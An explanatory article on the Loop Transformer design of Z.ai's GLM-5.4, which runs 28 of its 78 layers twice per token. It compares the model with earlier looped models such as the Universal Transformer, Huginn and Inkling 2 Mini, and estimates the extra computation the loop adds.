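# The Loop Transformer architecture of GLM-5.4

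## What GLM-5.4 is, and the parts of a transformer that matter here

GLM-5.4 is a large language model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which launched it on 23 November 2026. It has about 750 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, also called "weights". It accepts images as well as text, with up to a million tokens of input. A token is a word or a piece of one. Z.ai intends the model for programming and agent work, meaning long tasks in which a model plans, runs software tools and checks the results.

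Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks in which every token passes once through a stack of layers. GLM-5.4 has 78 layers and runs 28 of them twice for every token, with the same weights both times. Researchers call this design a looped transformer, and Z.ai calls its own version the "Loop Transformer". Looping adds computation without adding parameters. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but the launch post contains no benchmark scores for the model itself, as Maier notes in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (2026).

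### Launch and availability

GLM-5.4 appeared on 23 November in the menu of the Coding Plan, Z.ai's subscription for programmers, before the company had published a full account of the model's architecture, size or test results, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Z.ai formally announced the model later that day and opened it to every Coding Plan subscriber and to users of several coding tools, including its own ZCode. It promised an API (the interface through which other companies' software can call the model) once a safety assessment was complete, as 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported. People could also try the model in Z.ai's chat.

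Z.ai usually publishes the weights of its flagship models, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and study them, but it held back those of GLM-5.4. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's plan to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening". According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai also delayed the weights of the previous model, GLM-5.3, spending two extra weeks on safety evaluation before releasing them at the end of August and citing the model's skill in cybersecurity.

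The GLM-5.4 API launched on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). On the same day, the French AI company Mistral began offering the model from its own European infrastructure, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. China's national supercomputing platform added API access on 3 December, according to 赵's *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网* (2026). Press coverage up to 4 December shows neither a public download of the weights nor a technical report. Mistral's service suggests that at least one outside company has a copy of the weights. Until the public can download them, most of what is known about the design comes from Z.ai's own description, and outside researchers cannot run the model with the loop switched off to measure its effect.

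### How one token passes through a transformer

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers called the token's hidden state. A stack of layers then updates the hidden state, one layer after another. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with every entry in its vocabulary to compute a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the new token, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes through the stack.

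Each layer does two jobs in turn. The first is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. From a token's hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It then multiplies the token's query with the key of each earlier token (and its own), and the result is a score for how relevant each of those tokens is. After the layer has scaled the scores into weights that add up to one, it takes the weighted average of the values:

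attention output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The layer's other part is a feed-forward network, which separately transforms each token's hidden state, now containing information from the context.

Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it to what was there before. If h is the hidden state and f is the computation, the result is

h + f(h)

Engineers call this a residual connection, and it makes looping possible. Every layer takes in and outputs a vector of the same length, so the output of layer 54 can be fed back into layer 27. Layer 27 may not be able to do anything useful with it, however, because in ordinary training it only receives the output of layer 26.

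The keys and values that attention uses for earlier tokens stay the same once the model has computed them, so it stores them in the KV cache and looks them up for each new token. Every layer needs its own entries for every token, so the cache grows with the length of the text multiplied by the number of layers. It is small for a short question, but at a million tokens it becomes one of the main demands on the hardware running the model. A design that runs layers a second time may need a second set of entries for them.

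Many recent models, including those in the GLM-5 family, use sparse attention to limit the computation that long texts require. A small component called the indexer selects a subset of the earlier tokens, and the main attention step processes only those.

They also divide up the feed-forward part. In a mixture of experts, a layer holds many feed-forward networks side by side (the "experts"), and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The others are not used for that token, but the computer still has to hold them in memory because the router may send the next token to them.

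Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token in it requires another full pass through the stack. An ordinary transformer does a fixed number of layer runs per token, so its main way to use more computation on a hard problem is to write more tokens. A looped transformer can also do more computation on each token.

### Stored parameters, active parameters and computation

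The single number people often use for a model's size doesn't describe GLM-5.4 well, because the loop lets quantities that normally rise and fall together change separately.

Stored parameters are all the weights the model has. They determine how much memory a computer needs to hold it. At one byte per parameter, 750 billion parameters fill 750 gigabytes, far more than a single processor's memory, so Z.ai's model card for the base model, *GLM-5*, includes a start-up command that splits the weights across eight processors. A model of 3 trillion parameters would need four times the space. When Z.ai compares GLM-5.4 with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, it is counting stored parameters.

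Active parameters are the weights a model uses to process a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they are a small fraction of the total. The GLM-5 base model uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token, or a little over 5 percent.

Computation per token is the amount of arithmetic a model does for each token. An ordinary transformer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so 40 billion active parameters take about 80 billion operations per token, not counting the arithmetic for reading earlier tokens. Looping adds computation without adding parameters, because a layer that runs twice does its arithmetic twice but its weights are stored only once. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, which makes 106 layer runs per token, or 36 percent more than without the loop. If all layers take about the same amount of computation, the total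 rises from 80 billion operations to about 109 billion.

The number of active parameters may also change slightly. If the router selects experts again on the second run, it can pick different ones because the hidden state has changed, and the token then uses more distinct weights than it would in a single run. The total number of stored parameters is the same either way.

Mistral's product page lists GLM-5.4 with "750B Active Parameters", which is almost certainly the total number of stored parameters, mislabeled. If the label were correct, GLM-5.4 would have nearly nineteen times as many active parameters as the base model at the same price.

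The extra arithmetic also affects whether looping is worthwhile. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), a study of looped models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, found that looping can reach a given quality of text prediction with less training data. It cautions that saving data does not automatically save computation, because each loop adds work for every token. In its experiments, two-loop models saved both data and computation compared with ordinary models trained on twice as much data per parameter. Four loops could reduce the prediction error further, but with less improvement per unit of training computation.

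### The GLM-5 base model and its successors

Z.ai made GLM-5.4 by taking the GLM-5 base model, putting some of its layers into a loop and training it further. A base model is a network that has been through the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools.

GLM-5 dates from February 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active, and Z.ai trained it entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026). The model uses sparse attention, and its training data came to 28.5 trillion tokens. The technical report, *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026), gives it a score of 50 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, against 42 for GLM-4.7,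 and describes it as the new leader among models with open weights.

Three releases followed before the loop. GLM-5.1, in April, was a refinement of GLM-5 through post-training. It took text only, up to 200,000 tokens of it, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach* records. GLM-5.2 followed in June and changed more. In its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai presents a context of a million tokens as that version's main advance and also lists an improved architecture. The size hardly moved: another DeepLearning.AI article, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, puts GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters in total and 40 billion active. (Published totals for the family run from 744 to 754 billion. The spread is little more than 1 percent, and nothing in the argument about GLM-5.4 depends on it.)

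GLM-5.3, from August, is the most instructive of the three. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two share a base model. The gains were large, including a 50 percent improvement on Z.ai's in-house coding test. IT之家, citing Z.ai's figures, gives GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on the Intelligence Index. That is ten points above GLM-5, but the index changed versions between the two models, so the difference is only a rough measure. Still, it is clear enough that Z.ai made a model of this size much better without adding layers, parameters or loops. If GLM-5.4 does better than GLM-5.3, the cause may therefore be the loop, the additional training, or both.

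A smaller uncertainty is which model GLM-5.4 started from. Maier and Mistral both say "the GLM-5 base model", which could mean the original from February or the revised version that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are built on. The million-token context suggests the revised version, though Z.ai could also have extended the context during the later training.

Z.ai is also still working on larger models. TechNode reported that a member of the company's operations team described three months of scaling up both model size and the loop. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that the company's managers expect to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in December. That would be about four times the size of the current base model.

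### What the loop does, and two common misreadings

For each token, GLM-5.4 runs layers 1 to 26 once, as any transformer would. It then runs layers 27 to 54 twice with the same weights. Each run through this block is called a pass, and the second pass takes the hidden state from the first as its input. Z.ai, quoted by Willison, says the repeated layers work by "refining the hidden states from the previous pass". The last 24 layers run once, and the model uses their output to choose the next token. The total number of layer runs per token, 106, is the model's effective depth.

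The first pass through the loop ends with one vector for the current token, which must still go through at least 24 layers before it becomes a word. The second pass follows immediately, and GLM-5.4 produces a token only after that pass and the final layers have finished. This happens for every token, including commas, so it happens about a thousand times in an answer of a thousand tokens. The popular shorthand that the model "thinks twice" is misleading because it suggests that GLM-5.4 drafts an answer, reviews it and then improves it, when the loop has no draft to review.

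Someone who rereads a draft can use the last paragraph to correct the first, but the second pass cannot use later tokens, because attention reaches only backwards and those tokens do not exist yet. If the model takes a wrong approach in its third sentence, the loop cannot fix that sentence afterwards.

GLM-5.4 also reconsiders in the ordinary sense, which probably adds to the confusion. It writes a chain of thought, and Maier reports that Z.ai admits this can turn into "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction. This mechanism does not depend on a loop. GLM-5.3 has no loop and still offers adjustable reasoning effort; Willison ran both models at low, high and max. Users can read the chain of thought where Z.ai displays it, but the loop's two passes leave no text of their own.

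GLM-5.4 runs only 28 of its 78 layers twice, which adds roughly a third to the computation per token. Running the whole stack twice would mean 156 layer runs per token and about double the computation. *How to Loop Your Transformer* uses that design, which it calls "full-stack looping", as a point of comparison. GLM-5.4 makes the same number of passes for every token, however easy or hard the token is to predict. Z.ai says its next step is to vary the number, with more passes for harder tokens.

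## How looped transformers developed before and alongside GLM-5.4

Researchers began running transformer layers repeatedly in 2018, a year after the transformer appeared. Their designs repeat anything from a single layer to the whole stack. Some fix the number of passes in advance, while others determine it for each token. GLM-5.4 is modest in both respects, running about a third of its layers twice.

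### Universal Transformer: one layer and a learned stopping rule

Maier and a promotional article, 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), both name the Universal Transformer as a forerunner of GLM-5.4. Dehghani and colleagues introduced it in *Universal Transformers* (2018), replacing the stack of different layers with one layer that the model applies repeatedly. Like many transformers of the time, theirs had one half that read the input and another that wrote the output, and each half had its own repeated layer. Before every pass, the model adds two signals to the hidden state, one for the token's position in the text and one for the number of the pass. The weights are the same on every pass, but the pass number lets the layer compute something different on the fifth pass than on the first.

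Dehghani and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary transformers, which often failed at simple procedures such as copying a string longer than any they had seen in training. Copying repeats the same step as many times as the input requires. A stack of different layers has to learn that step separately in each layer, and can repeat it only as many times as it has layers.

The Universal Transformer can run for a fixed number of passes, but its more ambitious version decides for each token when to stop. It uses a method called adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves had published in 2016 for an older type of network. In Graves's original form, the method works like this:

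1. After each pass, a small extra unit computes a halting value between 0 and 1 from the hidden state: pₙ = σ(w · hₙ + b). Here hₙ is the hidden state after pass n, w and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
2. The model adds this value to the halting values from earlier passes.
3. If the total is below a threshold just under 1, such as 0.99, the model runs another pass.
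4. Once the total reaches the threshold, the model stops. It cuts the last halting value down so that all of them add up to exactly 1.
5. The result is the average of the hidden states from all the passes, weighted by their halting values.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the model stops after three passes. It cuts the last value to 0.2, and the result is

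0.3h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.2h₃

The averaging is needed because training changes a network's weights in tiny steps and follows the effect on the error. The halting values can change in tiny steps, but a whole number of passes cannot. Graves also added a penalty for every extra pass, since otherwise training does little to make the network stop early. Graves found the results sensitive to the size of this penalty, which is a weakness of the method. If the penalty is too high, the network stops before it has finished the work, and if it is too low, the network uses every pass available.

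Dehghani and colleagues applied the rule to each token separately. When one token stops, the model copies its hidden state forward unchanged, and tokens still in the loop can continue to attend to it. On a set of simple questions about short stories, the model averaged 2.3, 3.1 and 3.8 passes when the answer depended on one, two and three facts from the story, respectively. It received no labels showing which questions were harder. Individual counts varied a lot, though, so they were only a rough guide to difficulty. In English-to-German translation, the Universal Transformer scored 0.9 points higher than an ordinary transformer of the same size on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

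It did not become the standard design for language models, largely because it has few weights for the compute it uses. One layer run six times takes as much compute as six separate layers but stores only a sixth of their weights, and language models need many weights to hold what they learn from text. To make up the difference, the designer has to make the single layer much wider, which increases the compute for every pass. Later designs mostly repeat a group of layers and leave others outside the loop.

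### Huginn: a repeated core and a random number of passes

GLM-5.4's layout, with layers that run once on either side of a repeated block, closely resembles that of Huginn, a research model from February 2025. Geiping and colleagues described it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Huginn has only eight layers. Two entry layers convert the text into an internal form, four core layers repeat, and two exit layers turn the result into a prediction. In symbols, with e for the output of the entry layers and s for the state inside the loop:

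s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = core(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

prediction = exit(sᵣ)

The core receives e again on every pass, so the input cannot fade from the state however many passes run. Starting from noise pushes the network to learn to reach a good result from any starting point. As far as Z.ai's description shows, GLM-5.4 does neither. Its second pass starts from the hidden state that the first pass produced.

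Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes, r, at random for each training step. The average was 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. The core therefore had to give useful output after few passes as well as many. To adjust the weights, they traced the error back through only the last eight passes, because tracing it through all of them would have taken too much memory.

The model has 3.5 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 800 billion tokens. Because of the random draws, a user can choose the number of passes at run time without further training. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most with four answer options, Huginn got 35 percent right with one pass, 49 percent with four, 65 percent with eight and 70 percent with 32. Nearly all the gain came in the first eight to sixteen passes. School mathematics problems needed more passes. The model solved almost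 none of them with one pass and 35 to 42 percent with 32, depending on how strictly the scoring treated answer format.

Those gains took a lot of computation. The core holds about 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 passes through it take roughly as much arithmetic as using 48 billion parameters once. With its other layers included, Huginn at 32 passes uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, but it performed far worse than such a model. It scored 31 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25 percent. Its small number of stored weights and its short training both limited that score, and more passes could not make up for either.

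Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same layers and data but no loop. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved about 10 percent of the mathematics problems and the ordinary one about 2 percent. This is good evidence that the loop's extra computation is useful. But the ordinary model used less computation, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger ordinary model would have performed better than the looped one with the same amount.

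Huginn could also stop early without a trained halting unit. After each pass, it compared its predicted probabilities for the next token with those from the previous pass, and stopped when they barely differed. This rule is simpler than Graves's and has no penalty to tune, but making a prediction after every pass adds some computation.

### Mixture-of-Recursions: a router for passes

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae et al., 2025) trained a router to decide how many passes each token gets. This router resembles the one in a mixture of experts, except that it assigns each token an amount of computation instead of a sub-network. As Sebastian Raschka summarizes it, easy tokens can leave early, and harder ones receive more computation.

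Bae and colleagues tried two versions of the router. The first assigns each token a number of passes once, before the loop begins. This is simple, but the router may send too many tokens to the same depth, and training needs an extra term to balance them. The second scores all the tokens still in the loop before each pass and lets only the highest-scoring share continue, so the designers know exactly how much computation the model will use. But a token's rank depends partly on later tokens, which do not exist yet when the model is writing text, so the team had to train the router to choose based on each token alone.

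The tested models had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one comparison with equal training computation, a looped model with up to two passes averaged 43.1 percent on a group of standard tests, against 42.3 percent for an ordinary transformer with about twice as many parameters. That the looped model kept up with about half the weights is more interesting than its small lead. At the smallest size, the ordinary transformer did slightly better, perhaps because a very small model has no weights to spare.

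GLM-5.4 does not yet have a router like this. Varying the number of passes per token would save computation on easy tokens, but it would make a large service harder to run, because the service processes many users' tokens together and is most efficient when they all need the same operations. A token that stops early also has no keys and values from the later passes for other tokens to read.

### The turn to two or three passes

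By 2026, developers of larger models had settled on few passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which Raschka calls the first notable model with open weights to use the design, runs its entire 22-layer stack twice. Its developers trained it with this loop from the start, using 28 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as Huginn was trained on. They found that two passes were the best trade-off and kept about 75 percent of a standard architecture's token efficiency (how much a model learns from each token of training data). Further passes barely helped and made training much slower and more expensive.

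An essay from September 2026, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, includes a survey whose general pattern agrees with what the Nanbeige team found. As models grew, the number of passes fell from 32 in Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, to two in Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model released in July. The Ouro models use four. The survey also cites experiments by Fu and colleagues on models of 318 million parameters, in which plain looped transformers got worse between three and six passes and collapsed at nine, while a stabilized version could train with up to twelve. The AI model Claude Fable compiled the survey, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers, so the individual figures deserve some caution.

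Cost seems the most likely reason for this. An extra pass costs far more for a model that trains on tens of trillions of tokens and then serves millions of people than for a small research model that trains for a few weeks. If the second pass brings most of the benefit, the developer can put the money for further passes into more data or parameters instead.

### Inkling 2 Mini

Three days before GLM-5.4 appeared, the American company Thinking Machines Lab released a much smaller looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, and published its weights. The model is a mixture of experts with 26.4 billion parameters. It takes up about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on a good laptop.

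Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four blocks of six, according to Constantin's *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (2026). Each token goes through the two outer blocks once and through the two inner ones three times, which makes 48 layer runs. Looping therefore doubles the number of layer runs, whereas in GLM-5.4 it adds only about a third. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives 3.4 billion active parameters per token, or 5.4 billion if weights are counted each time the model uses them. By that count, Inkling 2 Mini's loop adds 59 percent to the computation.

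The company compared the model with a version without the loop. Constantin reports that the unlooped version cost 7.5 percent less to train but needed 140 percent more computation in use to match the looped model's quality. The company says this is because the looped model reaches the right answer in fewer tokens.

The small difference in training cost is a little odd. If the loop had been active throughout training, removing it should have saved about a third of the arithmetic. Perhaps the company looped the layers for only part of the training, or gave the unlooped version more parameters or data to make up for the missing passes. The company also removed two-thirds of the experts during training and then trained the smaller model on another trillion tokens with the help of a larger Inkling model, so several changes contributed to its final quality.

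Outside measurements support the saving in computation, but they also show that a looped model does not always write less than its rivals. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Intelligence Index, the same as the Chinese model Qwen3.8 27B, with about 2.8 times less computation. Inkling wrote 38 percent more tokens per task than Qwen, about 152,000 against 110,000, but needed less computation because it used about a fifth as many active parameters for each token. This is compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's finding, because the lab compared Inkling with versions of itself rather than with another company's model.

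Thinking Machines Lab also released a research version that can run with different numbers of passes. For people outside large laboratories, this is about the closest available way to compare a modern model with and without looping. The company measured the length of task the model could do without writing out any reasoning, based on how long the task takes a person. That length rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of multi-step reasoning, scores kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as the model had used in training. Scores on some long-text tests also improved.

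Scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve with more passes. The company concludes that knowledge depends mostly on the total number of parameters, and Huginn's weak result on MMLU fits that view. This suggests that looping could help GLM-5.4 with a long programming task but do little for a question about an obscure fact.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, soon to be released as GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*) that the loop covers part of the network. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, The Information compared the approach to that of Geiping and colleagues.

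OpenAI's response was close to a confirmation but lacked details. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". As quoted in the essay, he neither uses the word "loop" nor denies that Astra has one. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues criticized the article for causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's written reasoning legible. If Kahn's paraphrase is exact, this amounts to admitting some looping. Pachocki promised more details later. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not mention looping or recurrent depth.

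Pachocki's limit on depth does not reveal the number of passes. Running 60 layers twice gives the same effective depth as running 30 layers four times, and OpenAI has not published the number of layers in GPT-4 either. The essay's author guesses three to four passes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted there, points out that the statement would also be true of a model whose number of passes OpenAI could easily raise later. Huginn shows that such a model is possible, at least at a small scale.

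How much the loop contributes to Astra is just as uncertain. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computation. Thinking Machines Lab's 58 percent falls in that range, but the figure depends on the comparison, and the Nanbeige team's experience was less favorable. Raschka thinks the publicity was out of proportion and calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" that does much the same as making a model bigger. Astra's design is secret, so outsiders can't determine how much the loop helps. Astra is therefore weak evidence for Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.4, even though 新智元 presents the two models' developers as leading companies betting on the same technique.

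### Loops that carry information from token to token

GLM-5.4's loop stays within one token, and later tokens can use its results only through attention. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a network with a similar name but a different design, in which the final hidden state of one token feeds directly into the computation for the next. The network has 48 layers for reading the text and 48 for the recurrent part, so each token takes 96 layer runs. The chain of computation grows with the text, reaching 48,000 recurrent layer runs after 1,000 tokens.

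That would give a model a kind of running memory that is never written out in words. The recurrent part of Zhang's network is slower, though, because it has to process a prompt's tokens in order, while an ordinary transformer or one like GLM-5.4 can process them all in parallel. Zhang says the gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established".

Looping has also spread beyond language. In October 2026 FaceMind, a Chinese start-up, applied it to video generation with a model of 94 million parameters. In FaceMind's own tests on small, low-resolution videos, the looped model beat a model of 5 billion parameters on 7 of 16 measures, lost narrowly on 3 and clearly on 5, and could not be distinguished from it on the last. 新智元 nevertheless reports that the looped model beat one 53 times its size. Z.ai makes a similar claim, and such claims depend heavily on which tests are included.

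### What GLM-5.4 inherits and what it adds

Most of the basic design was public before Z.ai used it. Running the same weights repeatedly goes back to the Universal Transformer, and Huginn already had entry layers, a repeated block and exit layers. Nanbeige's developers had already chosen two passes. Unlike all three of the research designs from 2018 to 2025, GLM-5.4 cannot vary the number of passes.

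GLM-5.4's clearest novelty is its scale. It has about 750 billion parameters, while earlier looped language models had at most tens of billions, apart from Astra, whose size is secret. Nobody had publicly described a loop in a model that large. Results from small models may not hold in larger ones, and the number of passes fell as models grew, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

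Z.ai also started from a finished base model, whereas Huginn and Nanbeige looped from the beginning of training. Other groups had already converted trained models into looped ones, but Z.ai applied the method to the base of its flagship. The company's reason, Maier reports, is that looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind. Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026), an article written by AI agents, describes the comparison as being with models that do not share weights and receive the same computation.

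The same article lists three changes that Z.ai made to make the loop work in a model of this size. A gate limits what each pass writes into the hidden state, and the second pass reuses both the indexer's selection of earlier tokens and much of the first pass's KV cache. Like Graves's halting values, the gate is a learned number for each token and pass, but it controls the strength of an update and cannot end the loop.

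The table sets GLM-5.4 beside the main looped language models that preceded it.

| Model | What repeats | Number of passes | Looped from the start or converted | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer (2018) | A single layer | Fixed, or variable for each token through a halting rule | From the start | Small research models |
| Huginn (2025) | 4 of 8 layers | Random in training, 32 on average; free choice in use | From the start | 3.5B parameters |
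| Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) | A shared group of layers | Variable; a router decides for each token | From the start | 135M to 1.7B parameters |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | All 22 layers | Fixed at two | From the start | 3B parameters |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026, as reported) | Part of the network | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Inkling 2 Mini (November 2026) | 12 of 24 layers | Fixed at three; variable in the research version | Unclear | 26.4B parameters, 3.4B active |
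| GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | 28 of 78 layers | Fixed at two | Converted | About 750B parameters |

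## Which layers run twice, and how a trained model was converted

To build GLM-5.4, Z.ai had to choose a block of layers that would still work when given its own output as input, and then train the model further until running the block a second time helped.

### The route of one token

Suppose the token is "bank" in a sentence about a river. The model looks up the vector for "bank" and sends it through layers 1 to 26. In the GLM-5 base model, this vector has 6,144 numbers. The first three layers have an ordinary feed-forward network. From layer 4 on, every layer uses a mixture of experts, in which a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token and a ninth, shared expert processes every token.

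The hidden state then goes through layers 27 to 54. In the base model it would continue to layer 55, but GLM-5.4 returns it to layer 27 for a second pass through the same 28 layers. The hidden state then goes through layers 55 to 78, and the model compares the result with its vocabulary, which has 154,880 entries in the base model. The repeated block begins exactly a third of the way through the stack, ends a little past two-thirds, and accounts for 56 of the 106 layer runs.

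The layer numbers come from the diagram in Z.ai's launch post, as Maier describes it. A hands-on test of the model, TMTPost's *实测智谱GLM5.4｜雷霆大思考* (2026), also gives 78 layers, with 28 in the middle running twice. The main text of the base model's technical report, *GLM-5*, gives 80 layers, which is probably a rounded figure. The report's appendix lists 79: 3 ordinary layers, 75 mixture-of-experts layers and 1 layer for multi-token prediction. The multi-token prediction layer is an add-on that predicts further tokens ahead of time so that the main stack can check several at once. Without it the total is 78, which matches the base model's published configuration file as the research firm SemiAnalysis reproduces it.

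### How much computation the second pass adds

The figure of 36 percent more computation is based on the assumption that all layers need about the same amount, which can be checked against the base model's published dimensions. Each expert has three weight matrices of 6,144 by 2,048 numbers, or about 37.7 million weights, so the nine experts that process a token have about 340 million. Attention, the indexer and the router add roughly 176 million. All 28 repeated layers are mixture-of-experts layers, so each uses about 0.52 billion weights per token.

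| Layers | Runs per token | Active parameters | Computation, in parameters' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 26 | 1 | 13.1B | 13.1B |
| 27 to 54 | 2 | 14.4B | 28.9B |
| 55 to 78 | 1 | 12.4B | 12.4B |
| Whole stack | | about 40B | about 54B |

The active parameters add up to about 40 billion, which matches Z.ai's figure for the base model, so the method seems sound. GLM-5.4 does about as much arithmetic per token as an unlooped model with 54 billion active parameters. This is still an estimate, because Z.ai has not published a configuration file for GLM-5.4, and the revised base model behind GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 may differ in some details.

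The estimate also leaves out comparing a token with earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In the original GLM-5, the indexer does about 4,096 multiplications per layer for every earlier token. At 100,000 tokens that comes to 0.4 billion, not far below the 0.52 billion for the rest of the layer. The second pass skips this step because it reuses the first pass's selection, so the loop should add less than 36 percent on long inputs.

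### Why the middle of the stack

The first layers of a language model receive vectors that are still close to the token embeddings. They join pieces of words together and use nearby tokens to determine the meaning of ambiguous words such as "bank". The last layers turn the hidden state into a form that the model can compare with its vocabulary to predict the next token. If the output of layer 78 went back into layer 1, layer 1 would receive a vector suited to predicting the next token, although it was trained to receive one that represents the current token.

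Middle layers have more similar inputs and outputs than layers near either end of the model. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li et al., 2025) attributes this to the residual connection: all the layers add to the same vector, so they must share a format. That format changes fastest near the two ends, so looping works best in the middle.

Their experiments support the idea. They tried different ways of dividing TinyLlama, an open model with 22 layers, into entry layers, a repeated block and exit layers. The results were best when the entry layers came from the start of the model and the other two groups came from later on. In their main version, layers 1 to 4 run once, layers 11 to 18 repeat and layers 19 to 22 run once. They removed layers 5 to 10 to save computation. This division also did better than one based on ShortGPT, a method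 for finding the layers a model needs least.

The TinyLlama block sits later in the stack than GLM-5.4's, ending about 82 percent of the way through rather than 69 percent. So the experiment is good evidence for leaving both ends of the model outside the loop, but it provides little evidence about whether the block should start at layer 27 or layer 35. Z.ai has not published a comparison of different blocks.

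*Encode, Think, Decode* (2025), by Koishekenov and colleagues, is named for this division of labor. According to McLeish and colleagues, the team converted the open OLMo models, kept all of the original layers and trained with a fixed number of passes. That makes it closer to GLM-5.4 than the TinyLlama experiment is. Performance improved modestly, but the team did not report how much computation the results took, so it is hard to tell whether the gains justified it.

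Z.ai had also seen how much the choice of layers matters. *GLM-5* describes an experiment in which the company took GLM-9B, an older model with 40 layers, and limited attention in half of the layers to the nearest 4,096 tokens, without further training. When it limited every second layer, the score on a test of long texts (128,000 tokens) fell from 75 to 7. When it used a search to choose which half to limit, the score fell only to 54. Limiting attention is a different change from looping, but the experiment shows that equally large changes to a trained model can do very different amounts of damage.

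A whole stack can still be looped, as in Nanbeige4.2-3B, but that model was trained with the loop from the start, so its layers could learn to handle both early and late processing. GLM-5's layers had already specialized over 28.5 trillion tokens before the loop was added.

### Why Z.ai started from a trained model

Z.ai's stated reason for not looping from the start is that models trained that way perform worse than ordinary ones given the same computation. For GLM-5, looping from the start would have increased the computation per training token by about 36 percent. Z.ai could instead have used that extra computation to train the ordinary model on about 10 trillion more tokens, or to make it bigger. Looping from the start would be worthwhile only if the second pass improved the model more than either alternative.

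The evidence for Z.ai's view is mixed. Nanbeige's loss of token efficiency and Huginn's weak scores support it, while *How to Loop Your Transformer* and *Mixture-of-Recursions* each found cases where a loop was worth its computation.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A looped model usually does well against an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, which uses less computation per token. It does less well against an ordinary model that uses the same computation but has more parameters. Scale probably matters too, since the favorable studies used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Z.ai's statement is too strong as a general rule, but it seems a sensible reason not to risk a 750-billion-parameter training run on a loop.

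Z.ai also had a practical reason to convert an existing model. It already had a strong base model, and if the loop had failed, it would have lost only what it spent on the conversion. McLeish and colleagues tested how much starting from trained layers helps. They built two looped models with the same architecture: two entry layers, a repeated block of four layers and two exit layers. One started with layers from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and the other with random weights. Both then trained on about 120 billion tokens of educational web text, with an average of 32 passes through the repeated block.

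The model with Llama's layers started with a higher error than the model with random weights, but its error soon became the lower of the two and stayed lower. After 1,000 training steps, its score already improved with more passes on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, while the model with random weights scored barely above chance. By extending the two error curves, the team estimated that the model with random weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up.

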